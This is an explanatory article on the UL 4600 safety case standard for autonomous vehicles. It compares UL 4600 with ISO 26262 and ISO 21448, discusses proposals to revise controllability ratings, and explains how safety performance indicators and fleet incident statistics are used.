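# UL 4600: the safety case standard for autonomous vehicles

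## Before 2018: ISO 26262 and the vehicle without a driver

UL 4600 is a US consensus standard for judging whether a developer has made a sound case that its self-driving vehicle is safe without human supervision. The standards organisation UL published the first edition in April 2020. It addresses a gap in the car industry's older safety standards, which assume that a human driver is there to react when something goes wrong.

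Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who became UL 4600's lead technical contributor, had been writing about that problem for some years. Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) lists five areas in which autonomous vehicles are hard to test by established automotive methods, beginning with "driver out of the loop."

### Safety case, item and operational design domain

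A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its claims are statements that must be true for the argument to hold. A robotaxi developer might claim that its vehicle is acceptably safe on certain city streets, with a narrower supporting claim that the vehicle stops in time for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Test results would be evidence for the narrower claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, such as why trials with dummies on a dry track are enough to support a claim about people on a wet street at dusk.

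The safety case is older than self-driving cars. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace UL 4600's definition of the term to Defence Standard 00-56, the British Ministry of Defence's safety standard, which ties a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment".

The subject of a safety case is called the item. ISO 26262, the main international standard on harm caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles, defines an item as one or more systems that together perform a function of the vehicle, such as braking or steering. For a vehicle with no driver, the item must include the whole vehicle and the infrastructure, services and support on which its safety depends.

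The "given environment" is called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. In a traditional safety case, a human operator could be responsible for staying within those limits, as a pilot is for avoiding extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce the limits itself. It may need to refuse a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions change without warning and leave it outside its ODD mid-journey.

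### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 and the second in December 2018. Engineers who follow it define the item, list the ways it could malfunction, and pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone. They then rate each pair on three scales, described in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the vehicle is in that situation, runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

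If any of the three ratings is zero, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Otherwise, a lookup table gives either QM or an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Schildbach's shortcut gives the same results as the table by adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
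|---|---|---|---|
| S3 with E4 | B | C | D |
| S3 with E3; S2 with E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 with E2; S2 with E3; S1 with E4 | QM | A | B |
| S3 with E1; S2 with E2; S1 with E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 with E1; S1 with E2; S1 with E1 | QM | QM | QM |

Every requirement and component that serves a safety goal inherits the goal's ASIL. Tables in the standard show how strongly ISO recommends each development and test method at each level. The ASIL also determines the permissible rate of random hardware failures, which Schildbach gives as 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 per billion hours at ASIL C or B.

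Because of these tables, engineers often call ISO 26262 prescriptive in contrast to UL 4600, but the difference is one of degree. ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, though only for functional safety, meaning the risk from malfunctions. A developer may replace a listed method with another and justify the choice. Under the "proven in use" provision, a developer can even bypass the development process for a component with a long enough field record, if the observed incident rate is below a limit. That limit is 1 per billion hours for ASIL D and rises tenfold with each step down, to 1,000 for ASIL A. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the British vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, criticizes "tick box" mentalities among users of a standard that specifies what to do but not necessarily how.

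### The same fault with nobody at the wheel

Suppose a fault can weaken a car's brakes in everyday traffic. People could die, so the severity is S3, and the situation is common, so the exposure is E4. Most drivers would feel the weak response and press harder or steer clear, so the controllability is C2. The three numbers add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C in the table.

Without a driver, nobody can press the brake pedal harder, so C3 applies, the sum is 10 and the result is ASIL D. The permissible rate of random hardware failures drops from 100 per billion hours to 10, although the brakes, the fault and the street are the same. Schildbach expects this to happen generally at Level 3 and above on the industry's automation scale, where the system does the driving and any human aboard may be unable to take control.

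Giving one fault a stricter grade causes little trouble, but rating every hazard C3 leaves only the right-hand column of the table in use. Half of the 36 combinations in the full table come out as QM, compared with only three of the 12 in the C3 column. The grades rise together, and only severity and exposure distinguish one hazard from another. A fault that leaves time for a correction gets the same ASIL as one that leaves none if they are equally severe and equally common.

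How far this happens depends on whose reactions count. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) describes controllability as the possibility for "persons involved" to avoid an accident, and that phrase includes pedestrians and other drivers. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, counted these people's reactions when they rated the hazards of an unmanned truck that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. They rated a slow drift into the nearest lane C1 if a car driver can see the truck, since the driver will easily avoid it, and C2 if another truck hides the drift from the driver behind. Both cases received ASIL B. Failing to stop for a person standing on the shoulder received QM, since a person can step out of the way of such a slow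 vehicle.

Stolte and colleagues also used controllability as a design tool. They capped the steering angle, which made any swerve gentler and gave surrounding traffic more time to react. This lowered the goal of staying inside the lane markings from ASIL D to ASIL B, with ASIL D now applying to the simpler steering cap. Rating every hazard C3 would lose this benefit of having a third scale. But a slow, empty truck is a favourable case, and they expect controllability to be very low for driverless vehicles that carry passengers.

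Exposure is also harder to rate for an automated vehicle. For a human-driven car, engineers can take it from statistics on how people drive. Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. With a human driver, the analyst works out how often someone needs to brake much harder than that. An automated system that measures its own braking capacity can slow down and leave longer gaps, so how often it needs to brake hard depends on how the designers have made it drive. Warg and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, because the exposure rating is supposed to be an input to the design but here partly depends on it.

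Schildbach also raises a difficulty that no rating captures. ISO 26262 was developed around functions, such as stability control, that can switch themselves off when they detect a fault and leave the driver with a less capable but usable car. A driverless vehicle at motorway speed has to keep driving, at least until it has found somewhere to stop.

### Harm without a malfunction

All of this concerns things that break or deviate from their design. The scope statement of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they work as intended. Koopman and Widen see in this an implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. That is nearly true for an airbag, but a self-driving system with no faults can still fail to recognise what is in front of it.

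ISO dealt with this gap in a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It was in preparation when Schildbach wrote in 2018, and the full standard followed in 2022. It covers hazards that come from two kinds of insufficiency: a specification that leaves something out, and a technical limit such as a sensor's range. An insufficiency may do no harm until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. One incident that Koopman and Widen collect fits this description well. A robotaxi following an articulated bus detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software ignored the rear half in favour of the front, and it drove into the back of the bus.

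Under SOTIF, developers use analysis and testing to find hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of, shrinking the unknown set until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen object that this assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. They also find that the standard mainly addresses crashes. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, often because a vehicle had stopped in the road to avoid the risk of a crash. None of the reports definitively showed that anyone was harmed, but delaying a fire engine is a safety problem even if the stopped car has no broken part and hasn't hit anything.

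SOTIF extends ISO 26262 without changing its hazard ratings. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, treated the standards as complementary. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600 together as process measures.

### The case for repairing ISO 26262

Another option is to amend ISO 26262. For automated driving, Warg and colleagues would replace its hazard ratings with a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from damaged bodywork to deaths. Developers would set these maximums and sort every conceivable incident into types that do not overlap and together cover every case. Each type gets its own frequency limit as a safety goal, and the contributions of all types to a class must add up to less than that class's maximum. Because the types cover every incident, nobody has to list every traffic situation in advance. Warg and colleagues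 don't say what the maximums should be, and choosing them is the hardest part politically.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, including its controllability classes, is still in force in December 2026. A third edition is in preparation, and in 2024 both HORIBA MIRA and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) expected it in 2027. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Road vehicles*, lists Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, under a new title, "Product development at the item level". Part 5, on hardware, is further along. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* began on 14 October 2026. None of these notices announces a change to controllability. ISO has put guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in a separate document, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025).

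The most detailed proposal for controllability itself is *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026). The six researchers wrote it as individuals, though three of them, including the lead author, work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. The paper takes controllability to mean only the driver's reactions, a narrower reading than that of Warg and colleagues, and replaces it with two measures.

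The first is transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand over to its fallback system and reach a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder, before the fault causes an accident. Classes range from T0, a seamless handover to fully redundant equipment, to T3, no achievable fallback. A developer has to base the class on a lower confidence bound for the success rate under stated conditions, and report any gap between the designed and achieved fallback, such as when a blocked shoulder prevents the vehicle from pulling over.

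The second is predictability, or how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle before they must commit to a response. Shinde and colleagues would monitor four things: whether the vehicle moves in a way people expect in that setting, how early its intention becomes clear, whether its signals agree with its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four results sets the class, from P0 to P3.

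A simple rule combines the two into a controllability class:

C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. In the braking example, a reliable but degraded fallback (T1) and predictable motion (P1) would give C1 and therefore ASIL B. If following drivers were systematically unable to anticipate how the vehicle slows down (P3), the result would be C3 and ASIL D. Ratings could again fall in any of the table's three columns.

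However, Shinde and colleagues do not take that step. They present the combined class as supplementary evidence and state that it neither replaces the official rating nor relaxes an ASIL. Their caution is justified because the fallback is part of the design, and a developer who used it both to lower the ASIL and to satisfy it would be counting it twice. But if the official rating stays at C3, the table still does not distinguish between the hazards, and the combined class improves only the documentation.

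The proposal contains definitions and suggested tests, mainly deliberate fault injection and studies with human observers, but no experiments or data so far. The class thresholds have yet to be calibrated, and the paper describes the combining rule as illustrative. It also acknowledges that a limited test campaign cannot support very high confidence in a fallback. For example, 300 independent trials without a failure show only that the success rate is at least about 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

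Even proponents of a repaired ISO 26262 do not expect it to support the whole safety argument. They would use it to cover malfunctions, ISO 21448 to cover the intended functionality, and UL 4600 for the overarching safety case.

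## 2018 to 2020: what the first edition requires of a safety case

The idea for an overarching standard grew out of a talk on self-driving cars that Michael Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave at UL Ventures Day on 26 April 2018. A month earlier, an Uber test vehicle had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. After UL Ventures Day, Deborah Prince, a standards programme manager at UL, began discussing a standard with Wagner, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

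Edge Case Research, which Koopman had co-founded, developed the standard with UL. The company sells tools and services for checking the safety of autonomous vehicles, as The Robot Report noted, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. By 2019 the drafters had decided that the standard would specify what a safety case has to cover, and that both the safety case and the standard would change as experience accumulated.

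UL presented a review draft in October 2019. It also released the 13 December voting draft (UL, 2019), and the vast majority of that draft's content is identical to the first edition. The 31 voting experts came from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, and from Nissan, Intel, Liberty Mutual Insurance, the Center for Auto Safety, the US Department of Transportation and several universities. They approved the text after hundreds of comments from outside the panel, and UL published it on 1 April 2020.

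### Clauses and prompt elements

The first edition is 281 pages long, and its main requirements are in chapters 5 to 17. Koopman's companion book, *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), follows the same order: the safety case, hazards and risks, interaction with people, autonomy functions, the engineering process, dependability, data and networking, testing, tools and bought-in components, the life cycle, maintenance, safety performance indicators, and assessment.

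Each of these chapters is a list of numbered clauses. Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompt elements that name things the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists the five labels for these elements: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. In broad terms, a developer must satisfy every mandatory prompt, and every required one unless it cannot apply to the item. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended prompt must state a reason, while recommended prompts are optional. A pitfall describes a mistake to avoid.

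The fourth number in a prompt's label corresponds to its grade, with 2 for required and 3 for highly recommended. For example, clause 5.6.1 covers the role of safety culture in reducing risk, and its prompt 5.6.1.3 highly recommends using metrics to evaluate that culture. Clause 5.4.3 covers evidence about aspects of the item that are hard to reproduce, and its prompt 5.4.3.2 requires safety performance indicators, which are field measurements tied to claims.

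Many prompts are more concrete. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman described the collection to Mobility Engineering Tech as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. In a talk to a US mine-safety partnership, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case Research called the hazard lists "seeded", meaning they give developers a start. Developers are expected to add hazards specific to their vehicle and its ODD.

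A developer can respond to a prompt about snow by excluding snow from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. UL (2023) works through this case in the scope statement of the third edition. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the developer argues that the vehicle can end the trip safely enough by stopping in its lane. Because stopping there is also risky, the developer also needs evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where the vehicle operates for occasional stops to be acceptable.

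The same statement gives the example of unpaved roads without lane markings. Maps and geofencing, which confines the vehicle to approved areas, can keep it off such roads. But the argument also has to cover a paved road that is open to traffic but temporarily unmarked during repaving. In both examples, the developer claims that the vehicle will avoid a condition and cope if avoidance fails, instead of claiming that it can drive in that condition.

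### A perception clause worked into a safety case

Clause 8.4.1 concerns perception, which turns sensor data into a picture of the surrounding road users. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examines the clause as it appeared in the voting draft. The developer must support a claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least the false negative rate, which measures how often the system misses a real object, and the false positive rate, which measures how often it reports an object that isn't there. Developers may add "other relevant metrics".

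For a robotaxi that drives on certain city streets at up to 50 km/h, one fragment of the safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

- Claim: the vehicle detects pedestrians well enough for these streets.
  - Sub-claim: it rarely misses a pedestrian within stopping distance. Evidence: 40 misses in 20,000 recorded camera frames that each show one pedestrian, a false negative rate of 0.2 per cent.
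  - Sub-claim: it rarely reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Evidence: one such report per ten hours of driving.
  - Sub-claim: misses do not last. Evidence: the system never missed the same pedestrian in more than two frames in a row.
  - Sub-claim: the recordings are representative of these streets. Evidence: a comparison with pedestrian counts by district, hour and weather.

The developer needs both error rates because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A system tuned to report anything roughly upright will miss few people, but it will also brake for shadows, risking a rear-end collision.

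The sub-claim about lasting misses uses an additional metric, which matters at least as much as the rates. The false negative rate is 0.2 per cent whether the 40 misses are scattered or consecutive. If the camera takes ten frames per second, scattered misses each last a tenth of a second, but 40 in a row leave one person undetected for four seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres.

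UL 4600 does not specify what rate is good enough. The developer has to choose a figure and connect it to the rest of the argument, including how often people step into the road there, whether radar detects those the camera misses, and how quickly the vehicle brakes. The standard also does not prescribe how to run the perception tests. Hoss and colleagues found the same of ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448.

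### Goal-based and technology-neutral

Engineers call UL 4600 goal-based because it specifies what a safety case must establish and lets the developer decide how to establish it. It is also technology-neutral. For example, Prince said that it does not require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also does not require particular computers or software.

This freedom extends to how engineers work. According to the scope summary of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), no design process is mandatory. A company need not follow the V-model, a common scheme that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Any reasonable approach to listing hazards can be acceptable, and the order of the chapters does not imply an order of work. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) likewise describes the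 standard as "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process and safety methodology.

The first edition still requires developers to carry out some best-practice activities and produce some specific documents. One of these is a hazard log, a running record of the hazards they have identified and what they have done about each. They must keep this log whether they find hazards through fault trees, brainstorming or simulation.

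Koopman told developers that they have no flexibility "in how you describe that it's safe". Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the voting panel, said, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". A company that already knows how it wants to build its vehicle learns from the standard what it will have to explain.

### What the standard leaves out

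According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard deliberately omits performance criteria, a pass mark for safety, benchmarks for road-testing prototypes and requirements for the ethics of releasing a product. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk. Conformance therefore shows that a safety case meets the standard's criteria. UL said at publication that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

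The standard also excludes human driving and supervision. UL illustrates the boundary with a vehicle that should never hand control to a passenger but tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the attempt, because the vehicle has departed from its intended mode of operation, but not whether three seconds is long enough for a person to take over.

The Uber vehicle that crashed in Tempe was a prototype with a human safety driver on board. The main safety question about such a test is whether the driver can be relied on to watch the road and intervene. Because of this boundary, that question falls outside the standard that UL began to develop a few weeks after the crash.

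The first edition requires a security plan and includes some cybersecurity prompts specific to autonomous vehicles, but it does not cover cybersecurity in detail. It leaves battery safety, seat belts and airbags to other standards.

### Comparison with ISO 26262

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 differ first in what they count as damage. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, while UL 4600 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a loss. A loss is any substantive adverse outcome, from damaged property or a polluted environment to the death of an animal or a person. If a driverless lorry leaves the road and spills diesel into a stream without hurting anyone, it has caused a loss under UL 4600 but no harm under ISO 26262.

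UL 4600 and ISO 26262 also judge risk at different levels. In practice, car makers using ISO 26262 regard a system as safe once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks together. If a vehicle had 500 independent hazards, each expected to kill one person per billion hours of driving, a company might accept every one of them individually, but together they would cause a death every two million hours.

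UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk at the level of the whole item after mitigation. Prompt 6.1.1.3.a highly recommends summing the risks to determine this overall risk. Because this is a recommendation, a developer with a good reason can combine the risks differently, but the safety case still has to justify the total.

| | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as damage | Injury to people | Injury to people or animals, and damage to property or the environment |
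| Sources of risk | Malfunctions | Malfunctions, limits of the design, infrastructure, maintenance and human behaviour |
| Level at which risk is judged | Each hazard | The whole item |
| Guidance for developers | Methods recommended for each ASIL | Graded prompts, with a free choice of methods |

The last row of the table matters most for machine learning. ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that engineers can specify everything a function should do and then test against the specification. Hoss and colleagues report the view that nobody can fully specify perception, except by defining a set of training data, so nobody can fully verify it either. Under UL 4600, a developer can instead offer measured error rates as evidence and argue that they are low enough. The developer then doesn't need a complete specification, but the argument depends heavily on showing that the test data resemble conditions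 on the streets.

UL designed the standards to be used together. UL 4600 allows developers to use ISO 26262 but does not require it. In his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), Koopman expects most teams to use either ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's system-safety standard.

In the braking example, the driverless car's brake fault was rated ASIL D under ISO 26262. Records showing that the engineers had met ASIL D would be evidence in the UL 4600 safety case for a claim that the risk from brake faults is acceptably low. The safety case would also need claims about whether the vehicle recognises when it needs to brake, whether the depot replaces worn brake pads in time, and whether a software update could change how the brakes respond.

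### Who decides what "safe" means

The main objection to UL 4600 is that its definition of "safe" could let a company set itself an easy target and meet it. An item is safe if its risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which the developer writes. "Acceptable" in turn means sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in that same safety case. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that developers have latitude because they define what "safe" might mean and then show that they have achieved it. UL rewrote the terminology for the second edition, but Koopman said on its release that the intended meaning had not substantively changed.

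Defenders can point to three limits on this freedom. A safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The prompts stop a developer from quietly ignoring a difficult subject. And an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer, has to examine the safety case.

These limits work well against omissions. A developer that never considered unforecast snow will come across it in the prompts, and an assessor can object if the safety case omits it. The limits do much less to prevent lenient targets. Suppose two companies have equally good evidence, but one accepts a false negative rate of 0.2 per cent and the other insists on 0.02 per cent. An assessor can reject bad reasoning about either figure, but cannot look up the right one in UL 4600. UL treats how much risk society should accept as a matter of law and policy, outside the standard's scope.

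ISO 26262 is hardly more precise than UL 4600 about acceptable risk, since it defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts". But its severity classes, ASILs and hardware failure rates are the same for every manufacturer, so outsiders have some basis for comparing how two companies treated the same hazard. UL 4600 has no such common scale for the total risk of an item.

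Koopman and Widen proposed tighter definitions in 2024. They would count a system as acceptable only if it meets a set of safety constraints, which could include limits set by people other than the developer. One reason is that a total can hide who bears the risk. They imagine automation that halves road deaths overall but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. A city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, would then have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Under the current definitions, a developer can set a separate limit for pedestrians, but the definition of "safe" doesn't require it.

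They also warn that users who care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to read a standard's definitions in whatever way costs them least. This is a particular problem when the developer supplies the definition. The defence of UL 4600 therefore succeeds on what a safety case must discuss, but not on how safe the vehicle must be. The public has to rely on the developer's judgement for that, or on a regulator that sets a limit.

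### Complaints about length and timing

Some developers saw 281 pages and concluded that they had to do everything in them. Koopman answered that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", and that the list exists so that nobody misses something important. He compared it to a standard that helps manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards in infusion pumps, the devices that deliver drugs to hospital patients.

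He is right about prompts that plainly don't apply, but the snow example shows that excluding a relevant condition can take its own argument and evidence. A small company with a narrow ODD may have a simpler vehicle to build but many exclusions to justify. A shorter standard would reduce that work, but each team would then have to think of lightning and tyre treads by itself, and the prompts are meant to keep teams from overlooking such things.

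Others thought 2020 was too early for a standard, because a standard might lock in technology that would soon be outdated. Koopman replied that UL 4600 requires no specific technology and that UL can revise it at any time, with updates expected every year or two. Developers can also keep using an older edition for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance.

They are less convincing on the lack of experience. UL published the standard before the industry had deployed a mass-market self-driving vehicle, so the drafters had to anticipate many of the hazards without a long record of driverless operation. Developers also had few models to follow. Uber had published a safety case framework in July 2019, but in September 2021 Koopman still described creating example safety cases for UL 4600 as an ongoing project.

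## From 2020: safety performance indicators and what they can show

The first edition partly makes up for this lack of experience by requiring developers to keep checking the safety case against measurements once the vehicle is on the road. Chapter 16 covers these measurements, called safety performance indicators (SPIs). In 2020 an SPI was loosely defined as a performance metric specifically related to safety. That definition covered both collision counts and early warnings, such as one sensor's failures to detect pedestrians.

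Koopman came to think the definition of an SPI was too broad. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a June 2021 blog post, he complained of a tendency to call metrics SPIs when they had nothing to do with safety. He offered a more precise definition and credited much of it to Aaron Kane, who he said should be cited as co-author.

### A metric, a threshold and a claim

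Under the sharper definition, an SPI pairs a metric with a threshold to check a particular claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured rather than calculated from theory. While it stays on the right side of the threshold, the SPI supports the claim. If it crosses the threshold, Koopman calls this an SPI violation and considers the claim falsified.

Smooth cornering is his example of a metric that doesn't qualify as an SPI. Passengers like it, so a company may track it as a key performance indicator (KPI), a general measure of how well the product works, even though it may have little or nothing to do with how often the vehicle crashes. But rough cornering could result from sloppy control that also causes crashes. A developer who had evidence of this could add a claim about control accuracy to the safety case, set a limit on roughness and turn the KPI into an SPI.

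Even a safety metric, such as a camera's false negative rate, is not an SPI until it has a threshold. The developer has to work out that threshold from the rest of the safety case.

SPIs can also measure people's work, for example by counting maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or significant defects per thousand lines of code. Aviation already used the term for metrics from the operational phase and safety management. Koopman's definition adds technical metrics and design-stage metrics.

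The new wording took almost two years to reach the standard. Neither UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) nor UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists SPIs among the second-edition changes. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added what UL (2023) describes as a "more precise definition for one preferred form" of SPI, which suggests that the standard also keeps the broader sense.

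### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, such as collisions per million kilometres. A leading indicator measures something that tends to come before harm, such as a fail-safe activating more often than expected. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) lists more candidates, including how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how long it spends too close to the vehicle ahead, and how often several sensors fail together.

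A note in chapter 16 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. These indicators give a warning only after a loss, and they can also hide a growing risk. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) give the example of an aircraft that taxis itself along the runway's centre line. An operator might allow it to stray further from the line to get more traffic through. If no aircraft leaves the runway, the change looks harmless, and the operator may relax something else. Denney and Pai call this process practical drift. The number of runway excursions could stay at zero throughout, even though the number of times aircraft exceeded the original limit would rise from the start.

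Leading indicators help only if they predict harm. A prompt in the chapter on risk therefore highly recommends comparing their predictions with the lagging results and recalibrating the leading indicators. For example, if near misses fall by half but collisions do not fall, the developer is probably counting near misses that do not predict collisions.

### What chapter 16 requires

Chapter 16 requires developers to include SPIs in the safety case, to collect data on violations, and to use the data to improve the item. In practice this involves four steps. For the claim that a robotaxi detects pedestrians well enough, they might look like this, again with invented details:

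1. Define the indicator. On a public street there is no list of the pedestrians who were really there, so the developer compares three types of sensor. If two of them detect a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, that counts as a camera miss. The threshold is 0.2 per cent of frames.
2. Collect the data. Each vehicle logs its camera misses and sends them to the developer.
3. Analyse the violations. The rate reaches 0.5 per cent in one month, and the safety team finds that most of the misses involve people under umbrellas.
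4. Respond. The developer lowers the fleet's speed in rain, retrains the camera software and corrects the safety case.

The response depends on how much the risk has increased. It can range from shortening the maintenance interval to grounding the fleet.

Other chapters require developers to link SPI data to the vehicle configuration that produced them, because misses by last year's camera software are weak evidence of how this year's will perform. When developers analyse the safety impact of a software update, they must also consider whether the SPIs need updating.

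An on-board safety system monitors one vehicle and can stop it when something goes wrong, while an SPI checks the safety argument for the whole fleet. Some SPI violations may also trigger a shutdown, but often an individual vehicle can do nothing useful about them. In the umbrella example, the violation shows that the developer was wrong about the camera, even though every vehicle may have driven safely because its other sensors detected the pedestrian.

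The example also shows how an SPI can miss a false claim. If all three sensors fail to detect the same pedestrian, no vehicle logs anything, and the indicator shows no problem even though the claim is false.

### A budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres

Some violations are visible only in fleet data. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million km. A single incident may be within that budget or part of a trend that exceeds it.

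If the fleet has driven 50 million km and its true rate equals the budget, the expected number of incidents is 0.5. If incidents are also independent and the rate is constant, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. The probability of at least one is about 39 per cent. The table gives this and other probabilities for a fleet that exactly meets the budget and for two that exceed it.

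| Incidents in 50 million km | True rate equals the budget | Twice the budget | Five times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 26% | 71% |
| At least 3 | 1.4% | 8% | 46% |

If the developer treats a single incident as a violation, a fleet that meets the permitted rate has a 39 per cent chance of a false alarm. Waiting for three incidents reduces this to 1.4 per cent, but then the indicator will probably miss a fleet with five times the permitted rate.

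A fleet must also drive a long way without incidents before its record supports the budget. For 95 per cent confidence, the distance must be long enough that a fleet with an incident rate equal to the budget would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without an incident. That distance is about 300 million km, which 1,000 vehicles, each driving 300 km a day, would take 1,000 days to cover.

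Koopman's rule that a violation falsifies the claim is therefore too strong for rates. Three incidents in 50 million km are good evidence that the true rate exceeds the budget, but they would occur by chance 1.4 per cent of the time even if the true rate equalled the budget. A developer who repeats the check every month is more likely to see such a result by chance. The rule works better for claims without a statistical element, such as a claim that the vehicle never enters a closed road, which a single entry would disprove.

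Denney and Pai make the rule more precise by specifying an exposure, the period over which events are counted, as well as a metric and a threshold. For a target probability of one in a million, their indicator allows at most one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. However, an aircraft that exactly met the target would still have a 26 per cent chance of two or more excursions in that many operations, and so of violating the indicator.

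Accident statistics for whole vehicles have the same limits. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini wrote that a developer whose only evidence is accident-free driving must wait a long time before claiming a level of safety acceptable on public roads. The calculation behind this also assumes that the vehicle, the environment and the pattern of driving stay the same. According to another message in the discussion, that assumption is normally wrong, but the calculation still serves as a check on overoptimism, because evidence that is too weak under constant conditions is certainly too weak under changing ones.

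Leading indicators are the only practical way to learn quickly about rare harms. If a developer expects one near miss per 100,000 km, 50 million km should produce about 500, and chance could not plausibly explain 1,000. But near misses are useful only as far as they predict the rare harm, and there may be too few harms to check whether they do.

### Eleven challenges and eight meta-SPIs

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues at Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and two German universities looked for weaknesses in the whole approach. They observed that UL 4600 and related publications give many examples of SPIs but often don't state how these contribute to safety. They wrote out the missing reasoning as a separate safety argument.

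The top claim is that SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. It rests on three narrower claims: the developer has defined enough suitable SPIs, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds adequately. Ratiu and colleagues then looked for ways these claims could fail and listed eleven challenges, most of which concern incomplete coverage, weak prediction or late response.

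A safety case contains too many claims for a developer to attach an SPI to each. Even a claim with an SPI can fail without violating that SPI, for example when all three sensors miss the same pedestrian. In an open and changing environment, there may be no sufficient set of SPIs.

A leading indicator is a weak predictor when it does not give enough warning, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the warning will be enough. Finding the cause of a violation may also take too long.

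The larger the fleet, the less time a developer has to respond to a new fault. Suppose a fault causes a crash every 10 million km on average. If each vehicle drives 300 km per day, a fleet of 100 would take about 11 months on average to have its first crash, but a fleet of 10,000 would take a little over three days. A response procedure that worked in a pilot project could therefore be too slow after expansion, even if the developer changed nothing else.

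Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the ordinary SPIs are working. Five of them show the idea:

| What the meta-SPI detects | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| A loss with no violation of any lower-level SPI | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A violation at a high-level claim but none at the claims below it | The developer needs more lower-level indicators |
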